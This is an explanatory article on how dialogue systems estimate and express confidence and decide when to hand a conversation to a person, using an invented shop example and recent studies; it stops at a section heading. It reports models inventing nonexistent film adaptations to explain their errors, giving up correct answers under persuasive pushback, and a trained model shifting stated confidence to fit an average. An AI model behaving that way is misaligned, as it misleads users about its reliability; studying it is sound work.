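# Calibrated uncertainty and handover to humans in dialogue systems

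## What confidence, calibration and handover mean in a conversation

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people in ordinary language, by text or voice. Companies and public bodies use these systems to answer questions that once went to staff. Most recent ones run on a large language model, a program that generates text piece by piece. Their wrong answers tend to read as fluently as their right ones. The goal of calibration is to make a system's reported confidence match how often it is right, so that users know how far to trust an answer. Research on handover, which many papers call handoff or escalation, concerns when the system should stop and pass the conversation to a person. The two topics overlap when a system's confidence determines whether it or a person answers.

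Suppose a customer of an online shop types, "I want to cancel my order. Do I get the delivery fee back?" The account shows two open orders. Under its terms, the shop refunds the fee on any order that has not left the warehouse, but the terms don't mention express delivery, which the customer chose for one of the two. The system's best guess is that the customer gets the fee back. It can reply in five ways.

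| Reply | What the customer reads |
|---|---|
| Plain answer | Yes, we refund the delivery fee when you cancel. |
| Hedged answer | I think we refund the delivery fee, but express delivery may be an exception. |
| Clarifying question | You have two open orders. Which one would you like to cancel? |
| Abstention | I can't tell from our terms whether that fee is refundable. |
| Handover | I'm passing you to a colleague, who can see what you have written so far. |

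A hedge is a phrase that signals doubt, such as "I think" or "may". Abstention means declining to answer because of uncertainty. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of whether models hold back on unanswerable questions, defines abstention more broadly, as any response that avoids a direct answer, including one that only adds caveats or asks for details. The narrower sense is more useful in customer service because it separates "I can't tell", which leaves the customer stuck, from a question that moves the conversation forward.

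Abstention and handover are also separate steps. In the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a design for mixed teams of people and AI agents, an agent with weak or conflicting evidence first declares an abstention and gives a reason. A coordinating program then escalates the case to a suitable person. As a milder option, the agent can ask a human a short question with fixed choices and continue with a default if nobody replies in time. It might do this when it finds two active orders but the customer mentioned one.

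Before replying to a customer, the system forms a confidence estimate, an internal figure for the probability that its answer is correct, such as 65% for "yes, we refund the fee". It may turn that figure into stated confidence, a number or phrase that the customer can read. It then decides whether to act on its answer or leave the case to someone else, a choice that researchers call deferral. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) model the system as escalating if its estimate falls below a threshold and acting otherwise. If it escalates, software has to move the live conversation to a person who is free and has the context. Finally, the customer accepts the answer, checks it, rephrases the question or leaves.

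A fault at any of these steps can undermine the rest. An estimate of 65% doesn't help the customer if the text reads "Yes, we refund the fee." Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that users see only the generated text, not the model's internal probabilities. A model can convey its confidence accurately in its probabilities but inaccurately in its text, or the reverse.

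Without special instructions, language models almost always choose to answer. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) gave six models 1,832 real search-engine questions, more than half of which were ambiguous. The models asked for clarification or abstained on 3% of them. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports answer rates typically above 95%, even though the models could recognise ambiguity when prompted to look for it. Both results come from short factual questions. In their survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether findings from such tasks carry over to chat or customer care.

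Part of the explanation may lie in how developers train these models. In pretraining, a neural network learns from a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The resulting base model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and these probabilities are the most direct signal of its confidence. In the typical sequence that Kirichenko and colleagues outline, developers next fine-tune the model on examples of instructions and good responses, so that it follows requests instead of just continuing text. They then train it on human judgments of which responses are better, which makes the preferred kinds of response more likely. More recently, developers have added training on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and reward the model if it is right. A reward based only on the final answer is the same for a lucky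 guess as for a well-founded answer. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the later instruction and preference training makes calibration worse even as accuracy improves.

### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. For example, a system that answers 100 customers, tells each of them it is 70% sure, and is right 70 times is perfectly calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use almost the same example to show that calibration describes a whole set of answers and doesn't identify which of them are right.

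That system's confidence is no use for deciding which cases to hand over. With a threshold of 60%, the system keeps all 100 cases, and 30 customers get a wrong answer. If the threshold is 80%, staff receive all 100, including the 70 that the system would have handled correctly. If the shop has staff for only 30 cases and picks them at random, it will catch about nine of the 30 errors.

The system lacks discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, regardless of its absolute level. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the usual measure, AUROC, as a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. AUROC is the share of such bets that win. At 100%, the correct answer always ranks higher. The constant-70% system scores 50%, which is no better than a coin flip.

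Suppose a second system is also right 70 times in 100, but reports 99% confidence on every correct answer and 90% on every wrong one. Its average confidence is about 96%, which is 26 points too high, and a customer who sees "90% sure" beside a wrong answer is badly misinformed. Yet handing over every answer below a 95% threshold would send staff exactly the 30 wrong answers. With a log of past conversations, a developer could also correct the numbers by treating 99% as "right" and 90% as "wrong". Yang and colleagues list several standard ways to correct confidence after the fact. None of them can help the constant-70% system separate right answers from wrong ones, because they can only replace its one number with another.

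Both patterns turn up in real models, in less extreme form. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested open models from three families, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GLM-4, and found that their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well but was poorly calibrated. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, when they trained a small Qwen3 model with a reward that penalised the gap between its stated confidence and the outcome. The calibration error fell, but discrimination did not improve. The model had mostly shifted its statements among a few frequently used values until the average was right, which is a step towards saying "70%" every time.

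A model's estimate of its own accuracy can also be close to correct on average but far too high or too low for particular kinds of cases. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred eight models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often they escalated. For OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the estimate averaged 80%, against a true accuracy of 78%. But within particular groups of cases, it ranged from 38 points too low, on loan applications, to 27 points too high, on spotting toxic comments. A business that handles only one kind of case would not benefit from the accurate average.

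Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful than calibration for deployment. That seems right for a customer who reads a percentage and has to decide whether to act on it. It is less convincing for a shop that must pick 30 conversations out of 100 for its staff, where only the order matters. A shop that uses a threshold can find a workable one by testing on past conversations, even if the scores are all inflated. But if it calculates the threshold from the cost of an error and the cost of staff time, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju do, the estimates must be calibrated.

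### Ten cases and one threshold

Most systems fall between those two extremes. The table shows ten invented cases from the same shop, sorted by the system's confidence, with a threshold of 70%. In this example, a case counts as needing a person exactly when the system's answer would be wrong.

| Case | Customer's question | Confidence | System's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | When do you open on Sunday? | 98% | right | answers |
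| 2 | Where is my parcel? | 95% | right | answers |
| 3 | How do I reset my password? | 92% | right | answers |
| 4 | Does the warranty cover a cracked screen? | 90% | wrong | answers: missed handover |
| 5 | Can I change the delivery address? | 85% | right | answers |
| 6 | Can I swap this for a larger size? | 80% | right | answers |
| 7 | Do I get the delivery fee back? | 65% | right | hands over: needless |
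| 8 | Why was my discount code rejected? | 60% | wrong | hands over: warranted |
| 9 | Can I pay in instalments? | 55% | right | hands over: needless |
| 10 | Why did you charge me twice? | 30% | wrong | hands over: warranted |

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. If the system had answered all 10 cases, its accuracy would have been 7 out of 10. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers itself, here 6 out of 10. It got 5 of those 6 right, which raises its accuracy to 83%. Case 4 is a missed handover, because the system kept a case that a person should have had. Cases 7 and 9 are needless handovers, because the system could have resolved them itself.

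Moving the threshold trades wrong answers against needless handovers. At 50%, the system hands over only case 10. Coverage rises to 90% and there are no needless handovers, but customers 4 and 8 get wrong answers. To catch case 4, the warranty question, the shop would need a threshold above 90%, and the system would then answer only three questions and hand over four that it would have answered correctly. Only better discrimination helps with a case like this, where the system is confident and wrong. Of the 21 possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer has the higher confidence in 16, which gives an AUROC of 76%.

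Some papers use other names for these quantities. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) reports an auto-clear rate, which corresponds to coverage, along with the share of would-be errors that review catches and the share of wrong decisions that go uncaught. The trade-off predates today's language models. In *Time to Transfer*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020) built a handover detector for a Chinese shopping site. They wanted it to find every point at which a customer needed a person, and they counted false alarms as a waste of staff.

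They also listed the customer's negative emotions among the signs of a failing conversation. The table's assumption fails here, because a furious customer may need a person even if the system's answer is correct. A customer may also need a person when the system has no authority to give them what they want. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes an example in which only a shop employee may approve refunds.

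### Doubt about facts, doubt about wishes, and open questions

A single confidence figure also doesn't show why the system is uncertain. In the delivery-fee exchange, there were two reasons. First, the system was unsure of a fact, because the terms do not cover express delivery. The customer cannot supply that fact, so the system has to look further, hedge, abstain or hand over. Second, the system was unsure what the customer wanted, because it did not know which order they meant. A clarifying question settles this in one turn, whereas after a handover an employee would have to ask the same question. If the customer had asked whether express delivery is worth the money, there would be no settled answer, and an employee would be no better placed to give one.

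The standard terms for uncertainty fit conversation poorly. Machine-learning researchers divide uncertainty into epistemic, which comes from gaps in the model's knowledge and can be reduced with more information, and aleatoric, which is inherent in the task and so irreducible. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense classify ambiguous questions as aleatoric and recommend abstaining from them, while recommending retrieval or more training for gaps in knowledge. Baan and colleagues recommend clarification for ambiguity and abstention for missing facts. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, note that a clarifying question can remove ambiguity, so ambiguity is hardly irreducible. Theirs is the stronger position in a conversation, because the person who can answer the clarifying question is present.

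Goloburda and colleagues also measured what happens when the sources of doubt mix. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single correct answer, one with several acceptable answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War") and one too vague to answer. They tested 16 ways of estimating confidence on five models from 2024 and 2025. A method scores 1 if it sets aside the worst answers in the ideal order and 0 if it does no better than setting answers aside at random. Asking the model to state its confidence scored 0.61 on the questions with one answer and 0.26 on those with several. All 16 methods did worse once knowledge gaps were no longer the only source of doubt. A low confidence estimate may mean only that the model had several good answers to choose from.

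Models have trouble telling whether they are uncertain because a question is ambiguous or because they don't know the answer. Baan and colleagues showed models ten of their own draft answers to a question and told them to ask for clarification if the drafts reflected different readings of it, and to abstain if the drafts conflicted on the facts. Accuracy rose, but models still chose poorly between asking and abstaining. Of the questions on which a model chose to ask, 53.5% to 76.7% were ambiguous, depending on the model and prompt, compared with 58.5% of the whole set. Some models explained their factual errors by inventing ambiguities, for example by citing film adaptations that do not exist. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) also found that models readily call a question ambiguous but rarely admit that they lack the ability to answer it.

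Whether a clarifying question is worth asking depends partly on which answers the model can supply. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that can supply both answers has a reason to ask which film the user means. On the paper's account, a model that can supply only the second has no alternative answer to act on. A user who meant the 1967 film will then get the wrong name with no warning.

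Asking a question can also inconvenience the user. Under OpenAI's rules, its models should weigh that inconvenience against the harm a wrong assumption could do. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, a model should answer for the city in New York and mention that it assumed so. If a user asks for the roster of "the Giants", a name that several teams share, the model may reasonably ask which one. By that standard, the shop's system should ask which order to cancel, since cancelling the wrong one may be hard to undo.

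Kirichenko and colleagues divide questions without a settled answer into those with no documented answer and those whose answer depends on personal viewpoint. A clarifying question does not help with the first kind, because further details from the user would not make the answer known, so the honest reply is that nobody knows. OpenAI's rules call for ordinary conversation on matters of taste and, on most moral questions, for an account of the main views without taking a side. A confidence estimate is the probability that an answer is correct, so it has no clear meaning for questions of taste, which have no correct answer.

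## How a system estimates its own confidence

Language models do not produce a confidence figure such as the shop's 65% by default, so developers have to derive one. Their options depend on their access to the model. Many commercial models return only text. With an open model, developers can also see the probability of every token and the activations, which are the numbers each layer of the network computes for each token. Methods that need only the text are called black-box methods.

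### Token probabilities

The cheapest estimate uses the probabilities that the model computes anyway as it writes. Software can record the one for each token it picks. Suppose the answer "fully refundable" takes three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product, 0.36, is the probability of that exact wording. Long answers get small products simply because they are long, so Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, correct for the number of tokens, n:

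c = exp[(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n]

In the example, this gives the cube root of 0.36, or about 71%. It costs no extra call to the model.

The probability a model assigns to its output applies to one wording, so it can be low even when the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. For example, "We refund it" and "you get it back" give the customer the same answer, but the answer's probability is split between them. Zhang and colleagues tested this measure on three open models from 2024, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using three sets of factual questions. They sorted the answers into bands by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. This average, called the expected calibration error, ranged from 6 to 34 percentage points.

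### Asking the model whether its answer is true

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced a way around the wording problem. The system gets an answer from the model, then sends the question and answer back for the model to label "True" or "False". The confidence estimate, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "True". This takes a second call, but a short one, since the model produces only one word.

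P(True) has not worked as well on later chat models. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it had a calibration error of 15 to 44 points and did worse than plain token probabilities in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. One likely reason is that the model is judging its own mistakes. Another is that these models had instruction and preference training, which tends to make token probabilities less well calibrated.

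If the developer can't see token probabilities, the model can judge whether its own answer is correct. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, describe BSDetector, which scores "correct" as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "incorrect" as 0. This score makes up 30% of the final estimate, and agreement among repeated answers makes up the other 70%.

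### Agreement among repeated samples

A model that picks tokens with some randomness can answer the same question differently each time. If the answers agree, that is some evidence that they are right. Suppose the shop's system asks itself the delivery-fee question five times and gets these answers:

- Yes, we refund the delivery fee.
- You get the delivery fee back.
- The delivery fee is refundable.
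- We refund only the standard delivery fee.
- No, we don't refund the delivery fee.

The simplest estimate is the share of samples that agree with the answer given. Three of the five say yes, so it is 60%.

Semantic entropy, which appeared in *Nature* in 2024, measures how widely a system's answers to the same question spread across different meanings. A separate, smaller model checks each pair of answers, and two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. The semantic entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all groups, where p is a group's share of the answers.

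| Meaning | Samples | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fee is refundable | 3 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Only the standard fee is refundable | 1 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| The fee is not refundable | 1 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Total | 5 | 1.0 | 0.95 |

Five answers with the same meaning would score 0, and five with different meanings would score ln 5, about 1.61. Software that compared the sentences word for word would count all five answers here as different and report the maximum, although three mean the same thing.

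An entropy of 0.95 isn't a probability, so a shop that wants a threshold in percent has to convert it using questions with known answers. Wang and Zhang set aside 50 questions per test for this kind of adjustment. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, since five samples require generating five answers and comparing them.

The more serious weakness is that sampling can miss a consistent error. If the system relies on an outdated page of terms, all five samples may repeat the same wrong answer, and the entropy will be zero. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that a signal from ten samples of Google's small Gemma 3 4B model separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.9%. But the signal was the number of samples that were correct according to an answer key, which a deployed system doesn't have. It can only measure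 whether its samples agree. For 729 of the 2,000 questions in a separate calibration set, none of the ten samples was right, and wherever those wrong samples agreed, agreement alone would have signalled high confidence.

### Asking for a percentage

A developer can also instruct the model to add a figure, such as "Confidence: 80%", to its answer. This takes only a few extra tokens and works with any model. The model generates the figure like any other text, so it need not match an internal probability.

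Tian and colleagues (2023) made the early case for this approach in *Just Ask for Calibration*. As Cacioli summarises it, they showed that models trained on human preferences can state percentages that are better calibrated than their token probabilities, although simple prompts still produced overconfidence. Not every later model has shown this advantage. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, stated percentages were clearly worse than token probabilities in seven of nine combinations and about level in the other two.

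The wording of the request matters a good deal. Tian and colleagues also asked for several candidate answers, each with a probability, so that the model had to consider alternatives. A 2025 refinement, the verbalized probability distribution, adds the option "none of the above" and requires the probabilities to sum to 1. For the delivery fee, the model might write "refundable 0.60, not refundable 0.25, none of the above 0.15".

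Wang and Zhang compared this prompt with a plain request for reasoning, an answer and a confidence percentage. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the small Qwen3-4B model got about a quarter right with either prompt. Its calibration error was 64 points with the plain request and 20 with the distribution prompt.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small statistical model that uses a language model's activations to predict whether that model's answer is right. To build one, a developer runs the language model on questions with known answers, records the activations at a chosen layer and token, and trains the probe to tell right answers from wrong ones. This does not change the language model, and running the probe adds almost no computation to each answer.

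Probes can extract much more information than the model's text conveys. On Gemma 3 4B, Cacioli measured an AUROC of 55% for stated percentages, barely better than chance. The spread of the model's probabilities over the first token of its answer scored 70%. Simple probes scored between 62% and 84%, depending on the layer and token. The best used a middle layer at the last token of the answer.

A probe brings a different gain when the model's stated probabilities are less degenerate. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* compared a probe with the probabilities that an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model wrote after its answers. Both had an AUROC of about 76%, so the probe was no better at picking out wrong answers. But its calibration error was 4 points, compared with 9 for the written probabilities. Forecasts that the model put at 93% came true 70% of the time, and those it put at 75%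 came true only 44% of the time. The probe could also estimate confidence partway through the model's reasoning, before the model had answered.

A developer needs access to the model's activations to use a probe, which rules out most commercial models. How well the probe works also depends on the questions used to train it, so a shop would have to check that a probe trained on trivia still works on questions about refunds.

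### How the black-box methods compare

In the broadest comparison, published in June 2026, Wang and Zhang tested 24 black-box methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. They used three open-ended question sets, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA (questions within a conversation), and one multiple-choice set, TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Each test used 500 questions, and GPT-5.1 judged the open-ended answers against reference answers. The methods that aggregate repeated samples used five.

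The table gives averages over the four models. A higher AUROC and a lower calibration error are better.

| Method | AUROC, open-ended | Calibration error, open-ended | AUROC, multiple choice | Calibration error, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging words converted to numbers | 70% | 25 points | 75% | 20 points |
| One percentage after reasoning | 72% | 23 points | 76% | 17 points |
| Probability distribution, one call | 77% | 14 points | 79% | 9 points |
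| Semantic entropy | 76% | 16 points | 69% | 17 points |
| Probability distribution, five samples | 83% | 9 points | 84% | 6 points |
| SteerConf | 83% | 16 points | 76% | 10 points |

SteerConf asks the same question under prompts that range from very cautious to very confident. It lowers the estimate if the answers or the percentages change between prompts.

A single call that asks for a distribution did about as well as semantic entropy, which needs five samples (third and fourth rows). This is the most useful comparison for a system that has to reply quickly. The calibration figures for semantic entropy are weaker evidence than its AUROC, because they depend partly on the conversion to percentages.

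No method was best on every test. Two methods designed for a fixed list of options had the best AUROC on multiple-choice questions, about 86%. Taking more samples could make calibration worse. When asked for a single confidence percentage, GPT-5-mini answered 96% of the CoQA questions correctly, with a calibration error of 1 point. Averaging five samples raised the error to 11 points, probably because a few stray answers lowered confidence that had been about right. SteerConf's error on the same test was 44 points. Wang and Zhang suspect that GPT-5-mini reacted too strongly to the most cautious prompt.

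Most methods also had a lower AUROC on CoQA than on the other two open-ended sets. Wang and Zhang suggest that long conversational contexts add uncertainty that comparisons of short answers miss. If so, these methods would perform worse in customer service than their averages in the table.

### Why percentages bunch near the top

Cacioli reports that under simple prompting, the stated confidence of small instruction-tuned models is near the maximum in more than 90% of cases, whether or not their answers are right. For Gemma 3 4B the share was 97.7%, but only 57% of its answers were correct. A confidence threshold is almost useless for separating right answers from wrong ones when nearly all of them have similar scores.

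Models that reason at length before answering also tend to be overconfident. Wang and colleagues drew ten answers per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a confidence below 50%, and even the wrong answers mostly had high confidence. This pattern persisted after the researchers applied their reward-based training. When they moved the trained Qwen3-8B from an easier mathematics test to a harder one, its accuracy fell by 39.1% but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

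Models appear to pick up much of their tendency to state confidence near 100% after pretraining. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) used base and instruction-tuned versions of several models. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B stated an average confidence of no more than 52% on any of their tests, while the instruction-tuned version averaged 88%. The base model's lower numbers are not necessarily accurate. Wang and Zhang similarly warn that a stated number may reflect a learned style of communication.

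Bunching also varies with the model and the prompt. Gemma 3 27B, a larger relative of Cacioli's model, used both ends of the scale fairly often when researchers at Google DeepMind asked it to choose from a list of confidence categories. Its calibration error was 12 points.

### Where stated confidence comes from inside the model

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, a Google DeepMind study by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), examines when a model works out the confidence it states. The model might do so only when the prompt requests a rating, or it might form an assessment as it finishes its answer, store it, and retrieve it later.

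The evidence favours the view that Gemma stores an estimate of its confidence right after it answers. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break after an answer can't depend on anything that comes later. The researchers took the activations at that line break from a question on which Gemma was unsure and inserted them into a question on which it was confident. Its stated confidence dropped, although the second question and its answer had not changed. Swapping activations between two questions on which Gemma was confident did not cause this drop.

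Kumaran and colleagues then blocked the flow of information between parts of the text. When they cut off the final position, where the model produces its rating, from the question and answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control. When they cut it off from the line break, about 21% changed. Information about confidence seems to pass from the answer to the line break in the middle layers, and from there to the rating a few layers later. The effects were partial, and they regard this as the main route, though perhaps not the only one. They found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

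The stored assessment also contains information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. However, Gemma's stated confidence was less accurate than the average token probability alone, with an AUROC of 71% compared with 75%.

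Miao and Ungar studied why a model's stated confidence differs from what a probe can find in its activations. They looked for the directions, or weighted combinations of activations, that correspond to being right and to stating high confidence. They trained one probe to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the percentage it would state. Both worked, but the cosine of the angle between their directions was below 0.04, where a value near 0 means the directions are unrelated. Such a model can carry good information about its accuracy and still state a confidence that doesn't reflect it.

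The two probes used different prompts, one asking only for an answer and the other only for a confidence rating, which may partly explain the separation. When Miao and Ungar compared both directions under the rating-only prompt, the cosine between them rose to 0.26. When the model had to solve the problem and rate itself in one response, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so activations associated with high confidence tended to accompany wrong answers. Miao and Ungar call this reasoning contamination. To avoid it, they don't intervene while the model solves the problem. They obtain the rating in a separate run, where they adjust the activations so that the stated number matches the probe's estimate. This cut calibration error to between a quarter and a seventh of its previous level.

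In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched for the parts of the network that raise the confidence number a model gives. They collected confident wrong answers from two models with 3 billion parameters, then replaced each wrong answer with the correct one without changing the rest of the text. In some cases, confidence fell sharply with the correct answer in place, and the researchers used those cases to trace which components favoured high numbers over low ones. Most were in the middle and late layers, and they were largely the same across three sets of questions. Removing 3,000 connections out of more than 500,000 eliminated 74% to 79% of the lead that high numbers had over low ones.

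Adjusting just ten components cut the calibration error on one question set from 49 to 11 points for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 57 to 2 points for Llama 3.2 3B. However, the adjustment was the same for every question. On questions that a small model mostly gets wrong, lowering every confidence score would also reduce calibration error without making it easier to tell which answers are wrong.

All three studies needed access to the models' internals and used models with 3 to 27 billion parameters. It is still unclear whether the largest commercial systems work the same way.

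### Confidence over several turns

Customers often reply to an answer, sometimes to dispute it. A reply such as "I chose express delivery" should change the system's confidence because it gives the system new information, much more than "I'm fairly sure that's wrong" does.

Zhang and colleagues call a system calibrated over a conversation if its confidence matches its accuracy at every turn, given everything said so far. Their measure, ECE@T, is the calibration error among the answers given at turn T. Computing it separately for each turn can reveal a collapse in calibration after the first reply, which an average over the whole conversation could hide.

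In the experiment, a model answered a factual question and then received a message picked at random from a prepared set. Each message used a persuasive strategy to try to change the model's answer. Many more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The table shows the calibration error for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA before and after the first such message.

| Source of the estimate | First answer | Second answer |
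|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 6 points | 26 points |
| Agreement among samples | 20 points | 28 points |
| Stated percentage | 22 points | 42 points |
| P(True) | 23 points | 32 points |
| MTCal | 5 points | 2 points |

After pushback, the estimates erred mostly towards overconfidence. In 23.7% of the conversations where the token-based estimate rose, the answer had changed from right to wrong. A shop that checks its threshold at every turn could therefore hand a case to a human at the first answer but keep it at the second, even though the second answer was worse. Averaged over the methods tested, pushback raised the calibration error by about 10 points for both Llama and Qwen2.5 7B, but by only 3 points for Gemma 2 9B.

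MTCal, in the last row, is Zhang and colleagues' own method, a small probe on the model's activations trained to match the accuracy of groups of answers at each turn. Its calibration error stayed below 10 points throughout, and a version trained on TriviaQA performed almost as well on other factual questions.

Another of their comparisons points to a simpler remedy. They took the answers from later turns and scored each one with only the original question, leaving out the argument in between. For Llama, the calibration error of the token probabilities stayed between 7 and 9 points through five turns. This suggests that the argument in the model's input inflates its confidence. A developer with access to token probabilities could rescore answers this way without training anything, but rescoring would also discard any real information the customer gave during the argument, such as which delivery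 option they chose.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) measured a model's confidence in its first choice. The model chose an answer, received advice from a second model, and then made a final choice. Disagreeing advice shifted its confidence too much relative to agreeing advice. With its first answer hidden, the model was very sensitive to disagreement when its initial confidence was below a certain level, but tended to keep its choice above that level. Seeing its earlier answer raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. In an ordinary chat the earlier answer is always visible, so both this increase and the overreaction to disagreement apply.

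The two experiments used different models and tasks, but their results are compatible. A model may give up a correct answer too easily when someone objects, and then be too confident in the replacement.

Telling a model to be wary of pushback seems to help less than giving it a confidence estimate. Zhang and colleagues compared a prompt that urges caution about the user's feedback with two methods that use confidence. CARG, by Yubo Li and colleagues (2025), adds the confidence score to the conversation as text. ConfChat, which Zhang and colleagues built on MTCal, chooses each token using the probe's estimate and the tokens that scored well in the first turn. Both methods kept answers more accurate under pressure than the warning did, and ConfChat did best. However, ConfChat slows down each reply because it runs the probe on several candidate tokens at every step.

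## How confidence is put into words

If a shop's system estimates a 65% chance that a customer gets the delivery fee back, it can express that confidence to the customer by printing the figure ("I'm 65% sure"), attaching a fixed label ("confidence: medium") or hedging the sentence ("I think we refund the delivery fee").

A percentage preserves the estimate exactly, but it sounds odd in conversation. A label such as "medium" covers a range set by the developer. If that range is 50% to 80%, answers at 51% and 79% look the same, and the customer doesn't know the limits. A hedge reads naturally and can also show which part of the answer is in doubt, as in "but express delivery may be an exception". However, hedges such as "I think" have no fixed probability.

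### From phrases to probabilities

A developer needs a table that gives each phrase a probability in order to choose a hedge for an estimate of 65%, or to interpret a hedge. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built one for 115 phrases from psychology studies published between 1967 and 2022. Each value is based on an average of 336 human ratings.

The studies had asked people in different ways, so the researchers first put the answers on one scale. They left average probabilities unchanged, such as 72% for "likely" in the 1967 study. Where a study gave a range, they took its midpoint, so 55% to 85% for "likely" became 70%. They rescaled ratings of 1 to 7 to percentages from 0% to 100%. They then averaged the results, with some weighting for the prominence of the study and the frequency of the phrase, and got 65.5% for "likely".

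In the table, "absolutely certain" (92%) ranks below "certain" (96%), and "quite probable" (60%) ranks below "probable" (68%). This is likely because different groups of people rated these phrases on different scales. The number of ratings also varies widely, with 2,663 for "possible" and 27 for "most likely". A gap of a few points between two phrases therefore means little.

An average also doesn't show how much people disagree. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) reproduces figures from a 2023 survey that show the range of answers from the middle half of respondents.

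| Phrase | Median | Middle half of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 90% to 98% |
| We believe | 75% | 65% to 85% |
| Likely | 70% | 65% to 75% |
| Probably | 70% | 60% to 75% |
| About even | 50% | 50% to 50% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 10% to 30% |
| Improbable | 10% | 5% to 22% |

Half of the respondents fall outside these ranges. If the shop's system writes "we believe" for a 75% chance, about a quarter of readers will take it as 65% or less and another quarter as 85% or more. The spread for a phrase also varies between sources. For "likely", it was 10 points in this survey and 30 points in one of Duan and colleagues' older sources.

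Models add a further difficulty, because a phrase in their output may not carry the probability that people give it. Duan and colleagues looked for the values that best predict whether a model's answers are right. Their method, VOCAL, takes the average c of the values of all the hedges in an answer and adjusts the values to make this quantity as small as possible across many answers:

−z ln c − (1 − z) ln(1 − c)

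Here z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If each answer contained only one hedge, the best value for a hedge would be the share of answers using it that are right. VOCAL also pulls the values of similarly worded phrases towards each other, so that rare phrases don't get extreme values by chance.

The table compares people's ratings with the values fitted to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on a set of science exam questions.

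| Phrase | People | GPT-4o, fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| Confident | 90% | 84% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |

A reader who took "very likely" literally would have been badly misled. These figures are uncertain, though, because the researchers fitted them on only 300 questions per set, and the value of exactly 0% for "likely" probably reflects a handful of wrong answers. GPT-4o also chose its hedges from a list in the prompt and could use several at once, which makes it hard to attribute the results to any one hedge. The values measure how often answers were right, so they don't show how confident the model was when it wrote "very likely".

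There is firmer evidence that a table made for people fits models poorly. When Duan and colleagues used the human table to score GPT-4o's hedges on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the AUROC was 41%, which is worse than chance, so answers with stronger wording were wrong more often. Using values fitted to the model raised the AUROC to about 60%. The human table beat chance in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set, so people and models use hedges in partly similar ways. Values fitted to one model also worked reasonably well on others, with AUROCs of 60% to 72% on the science questions.

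### Models that sound surer than they are

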